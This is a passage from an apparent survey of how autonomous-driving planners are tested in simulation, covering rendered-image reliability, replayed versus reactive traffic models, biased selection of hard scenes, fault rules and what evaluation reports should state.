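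The images are trusted out to the largest distance at which this ratio is still at least 0.9, which is 3 metres for UniAD and 2 metres for VAD. The other two planners have no detector that could be read, so UniAD's limit is used for them. A simulation step is trusted if the ego vehicle is within the limit and its heading is within 10 degrees of the recorded route.

By this standard, 78 per cent of all steps were trusted, but only 64 per cent of the at-fault collisions with reactive traffic happened in a trusted step. Poor images may therefore have partly caused about 50 of the 139 collisions, and nearly half of VAD's. The heading limit is a judgement call, and tightening it to 5 degrees lowers the share of VAD's collisions that happened in trusted steps from 51 to 35 per cent.

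"Trusted" also means only that the rendered images are about as good as those rendered along the recorded path. Even on that path, UniAD's detection score was 30 per cent lower on rendered images than on the real photographs in a separate set of 17 scenes.

### When training makes a policy slow down

Replay is especially unfair to policies trained on hazards, because they tend to slow down early. In *OnCue*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two learned planners, LatentDriver and PlanT, on safe responses to pedestrians, cyclists and cars that emerge from behind an obstruction. They fine-tuned control versions only on ordinary recordings. The hazard training cut LatentDriver's collision rate from 78 to 24 per cent on generated hazards that a driver could still avoid after seeing them.

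They then tested both versions on 148 recorded encounters with nothing added. In 109 of these, the other road user was following the ego vehicle. The table shows the share of encounters in which the ego vehicle and the other road user collided, first for the control and then for the hazard-trained planner.

| How the other road user behaved, and which contacts count | LatentDriver | PlanT |
|---|---|---|
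| Replayed, all contacts | 3.4% → 23.4% | 2.5% → 34.2% |
| Replayed, only contacts that were the planner's fault | 2.5% → 3.4% | 1.4% → 2.5% |
| Followers brake, seeing the ego vehicle 0.1 s late | 3.4% → 4.1% | 1.4% → 2.5% |
| Followers brake, seeing the ego vehicle 1 s late | 3.4% → 6.1% | 1.4% → 11.3% |

The training made LatentDriver 20 points worse and PlanT 32 points worse when all contacts under replay are counted. The difference shrinks to about one point for both policies if only at-fault contacts are counted, or if following vehicles can brake almost immediately.

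The last row suggests that this correction can go too far. With followers that see the ego vehicle a second late, PlanT is still about 10 points worse. Ma and colleagues examined 13 of its rear-end contacts from one training run and found that in 10 the planner had slowed at more than 3.4 metres per second squared, the most they allowed the followers. Many real drivers would struggle to stop behind such a car. The problem is hidden if the vehicle behind is always held at fault or if the simulated follower has near-perfect reactions.

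### Traffic that is too obliging

AETHER's reactive vehicles have the same weakness. They respond within a quarter of a second, are never distracted, and can brake at 9 metres per second squared when almost touching the vehicle in front. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare this traffic with real driving. The true number of rear-end crashes for these planners is probably well below 195 but could easily be above 9.

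Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *nuPlan-R* that IDM vehicles keep larger safety margins than recorded drivers do, but at junctions they stick to the lane centre and push through where a person would give way. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) add in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* that IDM vehicles ignore a car in the next lane even when the two lanes are about to merge.

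Peng and colleagues replaced IDM with a model that learned from recorded traffic. The new model controls the vehicles that interact most with the ego vehicle, while the rest repeat their recorded movements. Each cell in the table gives two scores out of 100 for progress, comfort and safety, the first on randomly chosen scenes from the nuPlan dataset and the second on hard ones.

| Planner | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
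|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 91.6 → 75.2 | 90.6 → 67.3 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 → 60.3 | 85.0 → 73.4 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 83.2 → 68.8 | 88.5 → 75.7 |
| Recorded human drive | 75.9 → 68.8 | 94.3 → 85.9 |

On the hard scenes, changing only the traffic moves PDM-Closed from first among the three planners to last. PDM-Closed uses IDM to propose its own paths, so it may do better in traffic that follows the same rules. *MDG* (2025) reports a similar pattern on another nuPlan test, where switching from replayed to IDM traffic lowered Diffusion-Planner's score by 7 points and PDM-Closed's by less than one. Learned traffic may instead favor the learned planners, because they and the traffic model both imitate nuPlan's drivers.

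The human's low score in IDM traffic is mostly an artefact of replaying a recorded drive, which cannot adapt when the surrounding vehicles leave their recorded positions. In *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the recorded drive scored 86.0 on the hard scenes with replayed traffic and 68.8 with IDM traffic.

### Hard scenes chosen by one planner's failures

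The usual nuPlan test, Val14, has 1,118 scenes and is mostly easy. PDM-Closed, a planner that cannot change lanes, scores 92 on it. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) argues that a planner can do well on Val14 by following its lane and checking for collisions, without negotiating with other drivers.

To create a harder test, Test14-Hard, Cheng and colleagues ran PDM-Closed on 100 scenes of each of 14 types and kept the 20 lowest-scoring scenes of each type. The hard scores in the table above come from this test. Distelzweig and colleagues object that selecting scenes this way builds one planner's weaknesses into the test.

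In an extreme example, planners A and B each fail 20 out of 100 scenes, with only four failures in common. If a tester keeps only the 20 scenes that A failed, A fails all of them and B fails only four, although the two planners did equally well on the full set.

The real bias appears much smaller. In IDM traffic, PDM-Closed loses 16 points between the random and the hard scenes, while PlanTF loses 19 and Diffusion-Planner 14, so the scenes are hard for all three. In learned traffic, PDM-Closed loses 23 points and the other two lose 12 or 13. PDM-Closed's larger drop could reflect how the scenes were selected, but PDM-Closed may also perform worse in hard scenes when the traffic is less predictable.

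Choosing scenes by failure has another drawback, which is that it collects the simulator's mistakes. Hallgarten and colleagues examined the 51 Val14 scenes in which PDM-Closed scored below 60:

| What went wrong | Scenes |
|---|---|
| Ego vehicle started off the road or too close to an obstacle | 13 |
| An object suddenly appeared in its path | 7 |
| IDM vehicles drove unsafely, for example through a red light | 8 |
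| Basic planner failure, such as getting stuck at a stop line | 13 |
| Collision with a replayed pedestrian | 6 |
| Collision while merging with IDM vehicles | 4 |

More than half of these scenes (28) were faulty tests, and none required an interactive lane change. Even the ten collisions with pedestrians and merging vehicles were partly due to traffic that could not react. Test14-Hard was selected from the same dataset by a similar rule, so it may well contain faulty scenes too.

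### Hard scenes designed by hand

Hallgarten and colleagues built interPlan by adding obstacles, pedestrians and traffic to nuPlan recordings, or by changing the destination. It has ten scenes for each of eight scenario types: construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers, squeezing past a parked vehicle, overtaking a parked vehicle through the oncoming lane, and lane changes in light, medium and dense traffic. Some of the vehicles controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) brake as soon as the ego vehicle starts to enter their lane, and others brake only once it has fully merged.

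PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 on Val14 to 42, which was still the best of the existing planners. It never reached the required lane in any of the three lane-change groups, but it scored 62 in each because its drives were safe and comfortable. The average therefore overstates how well it handles these tasks.

Hand-picking scenarios also favours some planners. Hallgarten and colleagues added lane changes to interPlan because lane-following planners, which have a known weakness there, did so well on nuPlan. Distelzweig and colleagues tested a policy trained by self-play that scored 67 on Val14, far behind PDM-Closed, but was level with PDM-Closed on interPlan, at 42. InterPlan has only ten scenes of each kind, so a single failure can lower the score for that kind by up to ten points.

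### Unfamiliar drivers

Distelzweig and colleagues designed their own benchmark, BehaviorBench, to avoid choosing scenes with a planner. They took 1,000 random scenes from the validation part of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and the 1,000 with the highest interactivity score:

$$S=\lambda\sum_i w_i\,\min\!\left(\frac{c_i}{\tau_i},\,1\right)$$

Each *c* measures one feature of the recording and is capped at 1 so that no feature dominates, as one can in SafeShift's danger score. The weights are 0.30 for road users whose paths cross the ego vehicle's, 0.20 for time spent with a time to collision below 3 seconds, 0.15 each for changes of acceleration and of steering near others, and 0.10 each for the number of road users nearby and the distance to the goal. The factor λ is 1 if the route needs a turn or a lane change and 0.5 otherwise.

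A near miss on a straight road cannot score above 0.5, however close, so the selected scenes favour planners that are good at turning and changing lanes, even though no planner was used to select them.

The benchmark's main advance is its range of traffic. The other vehicles can be IDM drivers, copies of a self-play policy, a learned model of human driving called SMART, replayed recordings, or one of several driving styles. Distelzweig and colleagues trained the tested self-play policy only among copies of itself, rewarding it for reaching its goal and penalising it for collisions and leaving the road. On the interactive scenes, results were:

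| Other vehicles | Self-play policy, at-fault crashes | PDM-Closed, at-fault crashes | Self-play policy, goal reached | PDM-Closed, goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 0.5% | 0.9% | 96.9% | 30.6% |
| IDM | 4.0% | 1.7% | 80.2% | 24.8% |
| SMART | 4.6% | 1.0% | 81.5% | 31.2% |
| Aggressive style | 3.6% | 3.4% | 79.3% | 21.3% |
| Cautious style | 5.1% | 6.9% | 69.6% | 8.7% |
| Replayed | 21.2% | 3.1% | 63.7% | 21.2% |

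The self-play policy crashed about eight times as often among IDM vehicles as among other self-play vehicles, and nine times as often among SMART vehicles. PDM-Closed is a rough control because it did not train against any of this traffic. Its crash rate hardly changed with SMART, so SMART traffic is not much more dangerous in itself. The self-play policy had probably adapted to its training partners. PDM-Closed also crashed more often with the aggressive and cautious styles, so part of the increase there comes from harder traffic.

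Over 100 billion steps of training in simulation, the policy's crash rate stayed near zero in its own traffic but did not fall steadily in IDM traffic.

The 21.2 per cent collision rate under replay probably overstates the danger on a real road. The fault rule excludes most collisions from behind, so the collisions counted are mainly cases in which the policy drove into somebody. A policy that has learned to expect others to make room will do this in replayed traffic, which cannot react, but real drivers often would make room.

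The planners' ranking also depends on which scenes are used and how drives are scored. A drive scores zero if the planner causes a crash, leaves the road or fails to reach the goal. In IDM traffic, the self-play policy beats PDM-Closed by 45 to 24 on the interactive scenes but loses by 58 to 64 on the random ones. PDM-Closed scored low on the interactive scenes mostly because it failed to reach the goal, although it caused fewer than half as many crashes there as the self-play policy. The researchers' own hybrid of the two planners got the best overall scores, but it has an advantage because it uses the benchmark's scoring formula to choose some of its actions.

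### What a test report should state

A report should name the traffic model, the road users it controls, and how fast and how hard they can brake. *Driving is a Game* (2025) names its traffic models well, with a short definition of each of the three kinds of traffic it uses (replayed, IDM and SMART). Running the same policies in at least two kinds of traffic would show whether a crash reduction depends on which kind is used.

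Readers also need to know the fault rule, because the same collision can count differently under different rules. If a car hits the side of a moving ego vehicle at a junction, AETHER counts the ego vehicle as at fault, while BehaviorBench generally does so only if the ego vehicle was changing lanes. BehaviorBench replays pedestrians and cyclists in all its traffic but counts every contact with them as the ego vehicle's fault, even when a cyclist rides into its side. Reporting total crashes, at-fault crashes and the rate of hard braking would reveal a policy that avoids blame by stopping abruptly.

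The report should identify the planner or formula used to select the scenes and say how many faulty scenes the testers removed. Scoring the recorded human drive in replayed traffic is a useful check for faulty scenes, as it was for SEAL's hard recordings.

Overlap with training data is easy to miss when a test set is called held-out. AETHER's 55 scenes were held out from the training of its image-repair model, but they come from nuScenes, the dataset on which UniAD and VAD were trained. Ma and colleagues kept their 148 encounters out of the fine-tuning data, but warn that both planners' earlier training may have included them. Traffic can overlap too. A self-play policy tested on new streets among copies of itself meets no new drivers, so the report should list the traffic models used in training as well as the scenes.
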